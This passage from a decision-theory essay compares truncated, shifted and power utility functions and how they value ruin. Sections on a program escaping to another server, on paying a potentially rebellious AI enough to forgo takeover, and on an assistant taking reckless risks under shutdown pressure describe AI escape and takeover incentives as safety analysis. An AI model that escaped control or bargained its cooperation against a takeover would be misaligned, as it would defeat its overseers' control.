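The chance of ruin an agent will accept to double its wealth depends only on the ratio of its wealth to the floor. With a floor of one dollar, someone who owns $1,000 will accept up to a 9.1% chance of ruin, while a millionaire will accept only up to 4.8%, because the millionaire would lose more utility in ruin.

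Truncation removes fanaticism about ruin but not about gains, because the floor does not limit the effect of large prizes. With a floor of one dollar, the millionaire accepts a 50% chance of ruin if the prize multiplies their wealth by more than a million, and a 99% chance if the prize multiplies it by more than 10⁵⁹⁴.

### Choosing a floor

Du Buisson de Courson (2026), in *The desperation threshold*, argues that utility has a floor because at some level a person has too little to satisfy any need, and having half as much would be no worse. A safety net or defaulting on a debt can stop the fall in utility earlier. He also argues for a floor on evolutionary grounds, since natural selection favours behaviour that raises reproductive value, which cannot go below zero.

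Basic needs can include more than food and shelter. Du Buisson de Courson cites Adam Smith's remark that a day labourer would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. If social standing counts as a need, the level at which people are in serious trouble varies between societies.

A floor based on needs may suit bankruptcy, but it understates how bad death is. A millionaire with a $1,000 floor would accept up to a 9% chance of ruin to double their money, and few people would accept that risk of dying for a second million. For a millionaire to refuse any chance above one in 10,000, the floor must be about 10 to the power −3,004 dollars, which is far too small to represent a safety net or basic need.

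The problem with f is that it sets both the point where money stops mattering and how bad ruin is. Choosing f to match Weitzman's value-of-life parameter, which equals ln(W/f) under logarithmic utility, sets how bad ruin is, but it also determines where money stops mattering, whether or not that point is realistic. If ruin means death, it may be clearer to give death a separate utility, as Jones does.

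Millner regards the choice of a society's utility function for catastrophes as an ethical and empirical question rather than a technical one. He points out that a catastrophe can also change how many people exist, so society needs a view about the value of populations of different sizes, which a floor on consumption per person doesn't provide.

### Gambling near the floor

The truncated curve has a kink at the floor f, where the rate at which extra wealth adds utility jumps from zero just below to 1/f just above. An agent near the kink can therefore gain a lot of utility by winning a bet but lose very little if the bet fails.

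Suppose the floor is 1 and the agent has 1.2. It can take an even chance of winning or losing 1.1, which would leave it with 2.3 or 0.1. Because it values 0.1 as if it were 1, the bet has an expected utility of (ln 2.3 + ln 1)/2, or about 0.416. Declining the bet has a utility of ln 1.2, or about 0.182, so the agent accepts. With plain logarithmic utility, the bet has an expected utility of about −0.735, and the agent refuses.

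The same agent refuses small bets on a fair coin at even money, such as stakes of 0.1 or 0.2, and accepts only when the stake exceeds 0.24. A small loss would use up what it has above the floor, but once a loss would take it below the floor, a larger stake increases the prize without making a loss any worse for the agent.

A fair gamble leaves the agent's average wealth unchanged. If the agent's wealth W is less than e times the floor f (about 2.72f), its best fair gamble gives it a chance W/(ef) of ending with ef and otherwise leaves it with nothing. With utility set to zero at the floor, this gamble is worth W/(ef) units, which is more than the ln(W/f) units it gets by not gambling. For the agent with 1.2, these values are 0.44 and 0.18. Above 2.72f, the agent refuses every fair gamble. Below f, it accepts any gamble with some chance of lifting it over the floor, however bad the odds.

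Raising the floor to make an agent less preoccupied with ruin therefore widens the range of wealth in which it accepts some fair gambles. With a floor of $1, the agent finds some fair gambles attractive only if it has less than about $2.72. With a floor of $100,000, that threshold rises to about $272,000.

Du Buisson de Courson uses a similar curve, with a steep drop above a flat "rock bottom", to explain why poverty seems to make people both cautious and reckless. People just above the drop should avoid risk, and people below it should accept gambles that lose money on average. He compares the people below it to a football team losing 1–0 near the end of a knockout match. The goalkeeper leaves the net empty to join the attack, because losing 2–0 is hardly worse than losing 1–0.

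He cites evidence for both halves. In a sample of 17,000 Swedes, those with less money were less likely to put their savings into risky assets. In US states with lotteries, the average adult in the poorest 1% of zip codes spends $600 a year on tickets, compared with $150 in the richest 1%, although tickets return only about 70 cents per dollar. These are correlations, and either result fits the model unless researchers know where each person's threshold lies. A harder test is the model's prediction that risk-taking varies more among poor people than among rich ones, because small differences in resources move poor people across the threshold.

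A floor also affects who bears the losses. *Kinked Utility and the Demand for Human Wealth and Liability Insurance* (Sinn, 1982) assumes that utility is flat below the minimum wealth that society guarantees. It finds that even risk-averse people may then be unwilling to pay what private insurers need to charge. Suppose someone has $100,000, can keep $20,000 whatever they owe, and faces a 1% chance of a $1 million claim. An insurer needs at least $10,000 to cover the expected claim, but a person with logarithmic utility would pay only about $1,600, since most of the loss would fall on whoever made the claim. Sinn's *The BLOOS Rule/Gamble for Resurrection* connects this idea with the saying "you can't get blood out of a stone".

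### Elimination with nothing left to lose

An agent at or below its floor can be dangerous even when it is indifferent to being switched off. Suppose a program values only the money it can spend, has a floor of $100, and counts elimination as having no money. If it has $60 and no prospect of ever having more than $100, it is indifferent to shutdown. But if escaping to another server gives it a one-in-a-million chance of reaching $1 million, it prefers to try, because failure would leave it no worse off. Threatening to delete it or take its $60 would not deter it, and neither would the risk of harming other people, since its utility depends only on its own money.

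The operator can deter the program from escaping by giving it something to lose. Suppose the operator wants to take the program offline for repairs, with a 1% chance that it never runs again, and guarantees it a particular balance if it does run again. If the program tries to escape and fails, it is deleted.

| Chance that escaping brings $1 million | Balance needed for the program to comply |
|---|---|
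| One in a million | $100.01 |
| 10% | about $254 |
| 60% | about $26,600 |

A small payment is enough to deter long shots once the program expects to be above its floor. Deterring an escape attempt with a good chance of success takes a large payment, because the floor lets a prize compensate for a higher risk of elimination. A ruin-first agent would comply in all three cases without payment, since complying gives it a 99% chance of survival. Truncation therefore makes the agent more responsive to payment, but also more willing to risk elimination for a prize.

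### Caution and recklessness without infinite utility

The threat of termination can produce both caution and recklessness even when utility is neither logarithmic nor infinite anywhere. Jarne Ornia and colleagues showed this in their study of survival pressure, published at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025. Their agents play a fixed number of rounds but have to stop if their budget reaches zero. Each round's reward changes the budget:

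new budget = old budget + max(reward, −old budget)

The last term limits losses to the current budget. The value of an action is its average capped reward in this round plus the expected reward from later rounds, which is zero if the agent has to stop. The cap encourages the agent to take risks, although the prospect of later rewards makes it more cautious.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove several conditions under which one or the other prevails. If the budget could absorb the worst possible loss in every remaining round, the agent chooses the action with the highest average reward, as if nothing could stop it. With a smaller budget, it chooses the action most likely to survive the current round if that action's advantage in survival probability is at least

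(r + H − L) / H

Here r is the largest immediate reward the agent could give up, and H and L are the highest and lowest future values among budgets above zero. When many rounds remain, H is usually large compared with the gap between H and L, so a small advantage in survival is enough.

An agent that runs out of money loses exactly its current budget, b. It therefore chooses the action most likely to let it survive all the remaining rounds if b times that action's advantage in survival probability is at least the reward it gives up when it survives.

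The agent becomes reckless when its budget is small and few rounds remain. If any loss would exhaust the budget, the agent in its final round counts every loss as a loss of b, however large it is. An action's value is then its expected gain (the probability-weighted sum of its possible gains) minus b times its chance of a loss. Two actions' chances of a loss can differ by at most 1, so the agent will take the action with the highest expected gain if that gain exceeds every other action's by at least b.

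In one of their examples, a gambler starts with $1 and chooses between two coins in each round. The silver coin always pays $1. The gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability, so it pays nothing on average, but a gambler with $1 can lose only $1. The table gives the expected final budget for each first choice, assuming the best play afterwards.

| Rounds | Gold first | Silver first |
|---|---|---|
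| 1 | $5.50 | $2.00 |
| 3 | $6.88 | $6.50 |
| 9 | $9.50 | $10.00 |
| 10 | $10.00 | $11.00 |

Gold is at least as good as silver in games of up to eight rounds, and silver is better in longer ones. A gambler who maximises truncated logarithmic utility of the final budget, with a floor of $1, also starts with gold in a one-round game and silver in a ten-round game. With plain logarithmic utility, the gambler always chooses silver.

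Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave the game to three reasoning models: o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All three started with gold in the three-round game and silver in the ten-round game. When the prompt for the three-round game told them to answer quickly without thinking, all three chose silver. Gemini made the right choice for ten rounds but miscalculated, counting a loss as the full $10 when the gambler could lose only $1. Jarne Ornia and colleagues present these answers as illustrations rather than statistically significant results, and newer models have since replaced all three.

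In the other main example, an AI assistant talks with a user who may end the conversation. When the user's satisfaction is low, the assistant recklessly gives the very detailed answer, which has a 5% chance of a disastrous reaction, unless its planning horizon is longer than a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds. With longer horizons, it asks for more detail until satisfaction has risen, and then gives moderate answers.

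Harsher penalties don't help, because they fall below the floor. If satisfaction is 10, the assistant treats a loss of 1,000 the same as a loss of 100. Rewarding the safe reply, which is to ask for more detail, works. Only that reply produces a neutral reaction, so adding more than 8 units to the reward for a neutral reaction makes asking the assistant's best choice in the last round. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that a large enough bonus exists whenever a safer action shares no possible outcomes with the harmful one. The bonus can depend on the budget, so the designer can withdraw it once the user is satisfied enough for the assistant to have something to lose.

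## Shifted logarithmic utility

Adding a constant inside the logarithm also makes ruin finitely bad, but without putting a kink in the curve. An agent with shifted log utility adds a positive amount c to its resources before taking the logarithm:

u(x) = ln(x + c)

Ruin now has a utility of ln c, which is about −4.6 if c is one cent, the same as with a floor of one cent. The agent can again rank options that all carry some chance of ruin. Unlike an agent whose wealth is below a floor, it always prefers having more, even when it has almost nothing.

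The function's absolute risk aversion is 1/(x + c), which never exceeds 1/c. Its relative risk aversion is x/(x + c), which rises from zero at ruin towards 1, the value for the plain logarithm. When x is far below c, ln(x + c) is approximately ln c + x/c, which is linear in x, so the agent is nearly risk-neutral. The function is close to ln x when x is far above c.

Suppose c is $1,000 and the agent must bet everything it has, double or nothing, on a fair coin. If it has $10, the bet is worth $9.95 to it, almost the average payoff of $10. If it has a million dollars, the bet is worth only about $43,700.

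Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues (2011), in *Weitzman meets Nordhaus*, warn that zero relative risk aversion at x = 0 does not make an agent with nothing risk-neutral. Its utility is close to a straight line only when every possible outcome is small compared with c. If c is $1, an agent with nothing values an even chance of $100 or nothing at only about $9.

### Resources that cannot be lost

The constant can naturally be interpreted as resources that can't be lost in any gamble. For someone with $100 in cash and a $1,000 pension that creditors can't seize, applying the plain logarithm to the total predicts the same choices as applying a logarithm shifted by $1,000 to the cash. Bernoulli reasoned this way when he counted a beggar's earning capacity as part of the beggar's wealth.

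An agent without such a pension behaves as though it had one. For an agent that faces elimination, c has to represent something that survives the agent, such as things other people have made or money in a trust that will keep serving its goals.

The shift also moves the infinite fall in utility from x = 0 to x = −c, since ln(x + c) tends to minus infinity as x approaches −c. An agent that can borrow against its pension can reach that point, so it would give up any finite gain to avoid a chance of owing c. The shift therefore fixes the problem only if the agent's debts can't reach c.

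The table compares the largest chance of ruin that an agent will accept to double its wealth under each repair.

| Wealth, as a multiple of c or the floor | Shifted | Truncated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | anything below 100% |
| 10 | 21% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.8% | 4.8% |

The two repairs are interchangeable for a rich agent but very different for a poor one. The shifted curve is concave everywhere, so the agent refuses every fair gamble, including a 50% chance of doubling its wealth and a 50% chance of ruin.

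### When the agent stakes everything

An agent that refuses fair gambles can still be reckless with favourable ones. Suppose an even-money bet wins with probability 0.6, and the agent chooses a stake s of at most x. It maximises

0.6 ln(x + c + s) + 0.4 ln(x + c − s)

Setting the derivative to zero gives s = 0.2(x + c). This is the Kelly stake on the agent's total resources, including the part it can't bet. When x is c/4 or less, 0.2(x + c) is at least x, so the agent bets everything it has and accepts a 40% chance of ruin.

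| Wealth, with c = $1,000 | Stake | Share of wealth |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100 | 100% |
| $250 | $250 | 100% |
| $500 | $300 | 60% |
| $1,000 | $400 | 40% |
| $10,000 | $2,200 | 22% |
| $1,000,000 | $200,200 | 20% |

With plain logarithmic utility, the share is 20% in every row. Adding a constant to stop an agent from sacrificing everything for safety can therefore remove its aversion to ruin when resources are scarce.

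The agent stakes everything over a wider range of wealth when the bet is more likely to win. If the bet wins with probability p, the agent stakes everything when its wealth is at most (2p − 1)c / (2(1 − p)). With c at $1,000, this limit is about $20 for a 51% chance of winning, $4,000 for 90% and $49,000 for 99%.

The prospect of further bets makes the agent somewhat more careful, because ruin would leave it nothing to bet with. If it knows it can bet twice, with a 60% chance of winning each time, it stakes everything on the first bet only when it has $125 or less. An agent with $100 still stakes everything, and if it wins, it stakes the $200 as well, so its chance of ruin over the two bets is 64%.

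Truncation is worse in this respect. Suppose the floor is $1,000 and the agent is offered the 60% bet only once. It stakes 20% of its wealth if it has more than about $2,690, but everything if it has less. The shifted agent's stake changes smoothly with its wealth.

The constant can also make an agent accept a gamble that nearly always loses money when repeated. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014) describes a fair coin toss that multiplies wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. Average wealth grows by 5% a round. But one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 0.9, so almost every player who keeps playing loses nearly everything.

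A plain logarithmic agent declines to play. The shifted agent accepts when (1.5x + c)(0.6x + c) is greater than (x + c)², which simplifies to x < c. If it judges each round separately, it will keep playing until its wealth either reaches c, at which point it stops, or dwindles towards zero. This is reasonable for someone whose c is a real pension, since the most they can lose is small compared with what they keep, but if c is only a number a designer chose, the agent has nothing to make up for the loss.

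### A finite price for future consumption

The shift does remove the infinity in Weitzman's analysis of catastrophe. With present consumption at 1, his price for a sure unit of future consumption becomes

β × E((1 + c)/(C + c))

where C is future consumption and β is the weight on future utility. This can't exceed β(1 + c)/c, whatever the probability distribution of C. If c is 0.01, the price is at most 101β. Weitzman's complaint about arbitrary bounds still applies, because a constant ten times smaller raises the limit almost tenfold.

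Ikefuji and colleagues dispute that complaint using a model of the economy and climate. Their utility function, which they call Pareto utility, adds a constant λ to consumption inside a power function:

u(x) = 1 − (λ/(x + λ))^k

This utility function has both a lower and an upper limit. With moderate uncertainty, the best policy cuts carbon dioxide emissions by 9.1% in the first decade, whether the random shocks follow a normal or a fat-tailed Student-t distribution. With ordinary power utility and a coefficient of 2, expected welfare doesn't exist under the fat-tailed distribution.

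That comparison changes the distribution but keeps λ at a quarter of current consumption per person. A constant that large makes total collapse rather mild. With their value of 1.5 for k, society would accept up to about a 9% chance of zero consumption in return for unlimited consumption otherwise. The policy is therefore stable partly because of the assumption that catastrophe is not very bad.

### Menger's objection

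Neither the floor nor the shift limits utility from above. For any number M, shifted log utility exceeds M once x is greater than e^M − c. Menger objected to unbounded utility functions because someone can always design a lottery whose prizes grow fast enough to make its expected utility infinite.

His argument replaces the prizes in the St Petersburg game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* presents a version that pays $100 if heads first comes up on the first toss, $10,000 on the second, $100 million on the third, and 10 to the power 2ⁿ dollars on toss n. Using logarithms to base 10, the prize on toss n has a utility of 2ⁿ and a probability of 1/2ⁿ, so each possible toss adds exactly 1 to expected utility. The total is infinite, although half the time the game pays only $100. Adding c inside the logarithm makes each term slightly larger, so the total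 is still infinite.

The recipe works for any utility function without an upper limit. Peters (2011) recounts in *Menger 1934 revisited* that Arrow described it in general terms. For each n, one finds a sum of money with a utility of 2ⁿ and makes that sum the prize.

A shifted agent prefers a one-in-a-trillion chance of a ticket, with ruin otherwise, to any sure fortune. The ticket has infinite expected utility, and the shift makes the utility of ruin finite, so the gamble's expected utility is also infinite. The continuity axiom fails again, this time because of an infinitely good lottery instead of an infinitely bad outcome. Under plain logarithmic utility, the same gamble combines a positive and a negative infinity, so its expected utility is undefined, and the ruin-first rule rejects it in favour of the sure fortune. Ikefuji and colleagues state the general result that expected utility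 is finite for every probability distribution only if the utility function is bounded.

Peters replies that Menger made a mathematical error. To price a ticket, Bernoulli calculated the expected gain in utility as if the ticket were free, then subtracted the utility lost by paying for it. Menger left out the subtraction. With plain logarithmic utility, the loss from paying becomes infinite as the price approaches the buyer's entire wealth W. If the game stops after n tosses and each toss adds 1 to expected utility, the highest acceptable price is W(1 − e^(−n)), which is always less than W.

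This reply depends on ruin having infinite disvalue, which the shift removes. Spending all of W now lowers utility by only ln((W + c)/c). For a buyer with a million dollars and a c of $1, that is about 13.8, so they would pay everything they have for a game with as few as 14 tosses.

Peters and Gell-Mann also find no good reason to require bounded utility. They judge a gamble by how fast wealth grows when a player repeats it, which leads to the logarithm when gains and losses multiply wealth. But they exclude the case of a player who bets on a coin toss and then drops dead. An agent that risks elimination is close to that case, since losing ends the repetition their argument depends on.

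A more practical reply is that nobody could pay the larger prizes. If the bank has only 10³⁰ dollars, every prize from the fifth toss onwards is 10³⁰ dollars, and the game's expected utility is finite. But the enormous prizes still make a ticket worth about $750,000 to an agent with no other wealth and a c of $1, even though three times out of four it pays $10,000 or less.

### The price of cooperation

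That pull is expensive when the prize is the universe. In Forethought's example, a rebellious AI has a 50% chance of taking over and a 50% chance of ending with nothing, while a cooperative one has a 51% chance of receiving x dollars. Suppose the universe is worth 10³⁰ dollars and the AI has shifted log utility with c = 1, so that ruin has a utility of zero. It cooperates when

0.51 × ln(x + 1) > 0.5 × ln(10³⁰ + 1)

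The payment must exceed about 2.6 × 10²⁹ dollars, which is about a quarter of the universe's value. A risk-neutral AI would require 98% of the universe's value, and the CARA agent in the original example would accept $394.

The price depends heavily on the two probabilities, because the ratio between them multiplies the exponent.

| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Payment needed if 51% likely to arrive | Payment needed if 99% likely to arrive |
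|---|---|---|
| 1% | about $3 | about $1 |
| 10% | about $760,000 | about $1,070 |
| 50% | 2.6 × 10²⁹ dollars | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ dollars |

A small payment can satisfy a shifted agent that has little hope of winning, but if the agent has an even chance of winning, no feasible payment will satisfy it, even if it is almost certain of being paid.

Raising c increases the necessary payment. If the AI keeps a million dollars whatever it does, the payment rises to $3.4 × 10²⁹, because the guarantee makes a failed rebellion less bad for the AI. Lowering c makes failure worse and so reduces the payment, but very slowly. To bring the payment down to $1,000, c must be about 10 to the power −1,347 dollars. An agent with this c and a million dollars would refuse a gamble to double its money if the chance of ruin were above about one in 4,500.

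The shift does let an AI experience ruin during training, which plain logarithmic utility makes impossible. Under Forethought's scheme of paying an AI according to its reward, a reward of R would multiply x + c by e^(βR), so a reward of −ln((x + c)/c)/β would leave the AI with nothing. But to set that reward, the trainer would have to know how much wealth the AI thinks it has. Training towards CARA avoids this problem. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) pursue that goal in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* by training models on a written description of a CARA agent's character.

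### Power utilities with a coefficient below 1

Another way to make the disvalue of ruin finite is to replace the logarithm with a CRRA function whose coefficient γ is below 1, such as the square root. The agent then makes the same proportional choices at every level of wealth and still keeps some wealth in reserve whenever it can choose its stake.

| Coefficient γ | Share staked on the 60% bet | Largest chance of ruin accepted to double wealth | Payment needed to prevent rebellion |
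|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 29% | 9.6 × 10²⁹ dollars |
| 0.9 | 22% | 6.7% | 8.2 × 10²⁹ dollars |
| 0.99 | 20% | 0.7% | 1.4 × 10²⁹ dollars |
| 0.999 | 20% | 0.07% | 2.5 × 10²¹ dollars |

These agents bet sensibly when poor, but those with coefficients of 0.5 and 0.9 require a larger share of the universe as payment than the shifted agent with c = 1. A coefficient of about 0.9997 lowers the payment to $1,000. That agent won't accept more than about a one in 4,500 chance of ruin to double its wealth, much like the shifted agent with the same payment. Both functions lower the payment by making ruin very bad.

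Menger's method also produces games with infinite expected utility for these functions, and with smaller prizes. For the square root, a game that pays 4ⁿ dollars on toss n is enough, because the square root of 4ⁿ is 2ⁿ. Weitzman's price also remains infinite under these functions, because marginal utility still approaches infinity as consumption approaches zero.

### What each repair gives up

| Property | Plain log | Truncated log | Shifted log | CRRA below 1 |
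|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the same choices at every scale | yes | only above the floor | no | yes |
| Always keeps something back when free to choose its stake | yes | no | no | yes |
| Refuses every fair gamble | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Refuses double or nothing at any odds short of certainty | yes | no | no | no |

Any function that assigns a finite utility to ruin and always assigns higher utility to more wealth must give up the property in the last row. If losing everything lowers utility by a finite amount and doubling one's wealth raises it, the bet is worthwhile when the chance of winning is high enough. Which other properties are lost depends on the repair. Truncation and the shift both introduce a fixed amount of money, f or c, so an agent's choices depend on how its wealth compares with that amount, and not only on proportions.

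A designer who wants an AI that is cheap to satisfy needs a utility function that is bounded above as well as below. The function that Ikefuji and colleagues use is bounded above, and with k = 1 it becomes 1 − c/(x + c), a shifted version of CRRA utility with a coefficient of 2. If c is $1, an AI with this utility function cooperates for any payment above $50, whereas an AI with the shifted logarithm requires 2.6 × 10²⁹ dollars. But the function's slope at zero is still finite, so the AI stakes everything on the 60% bet when it has less than about 11 cents.
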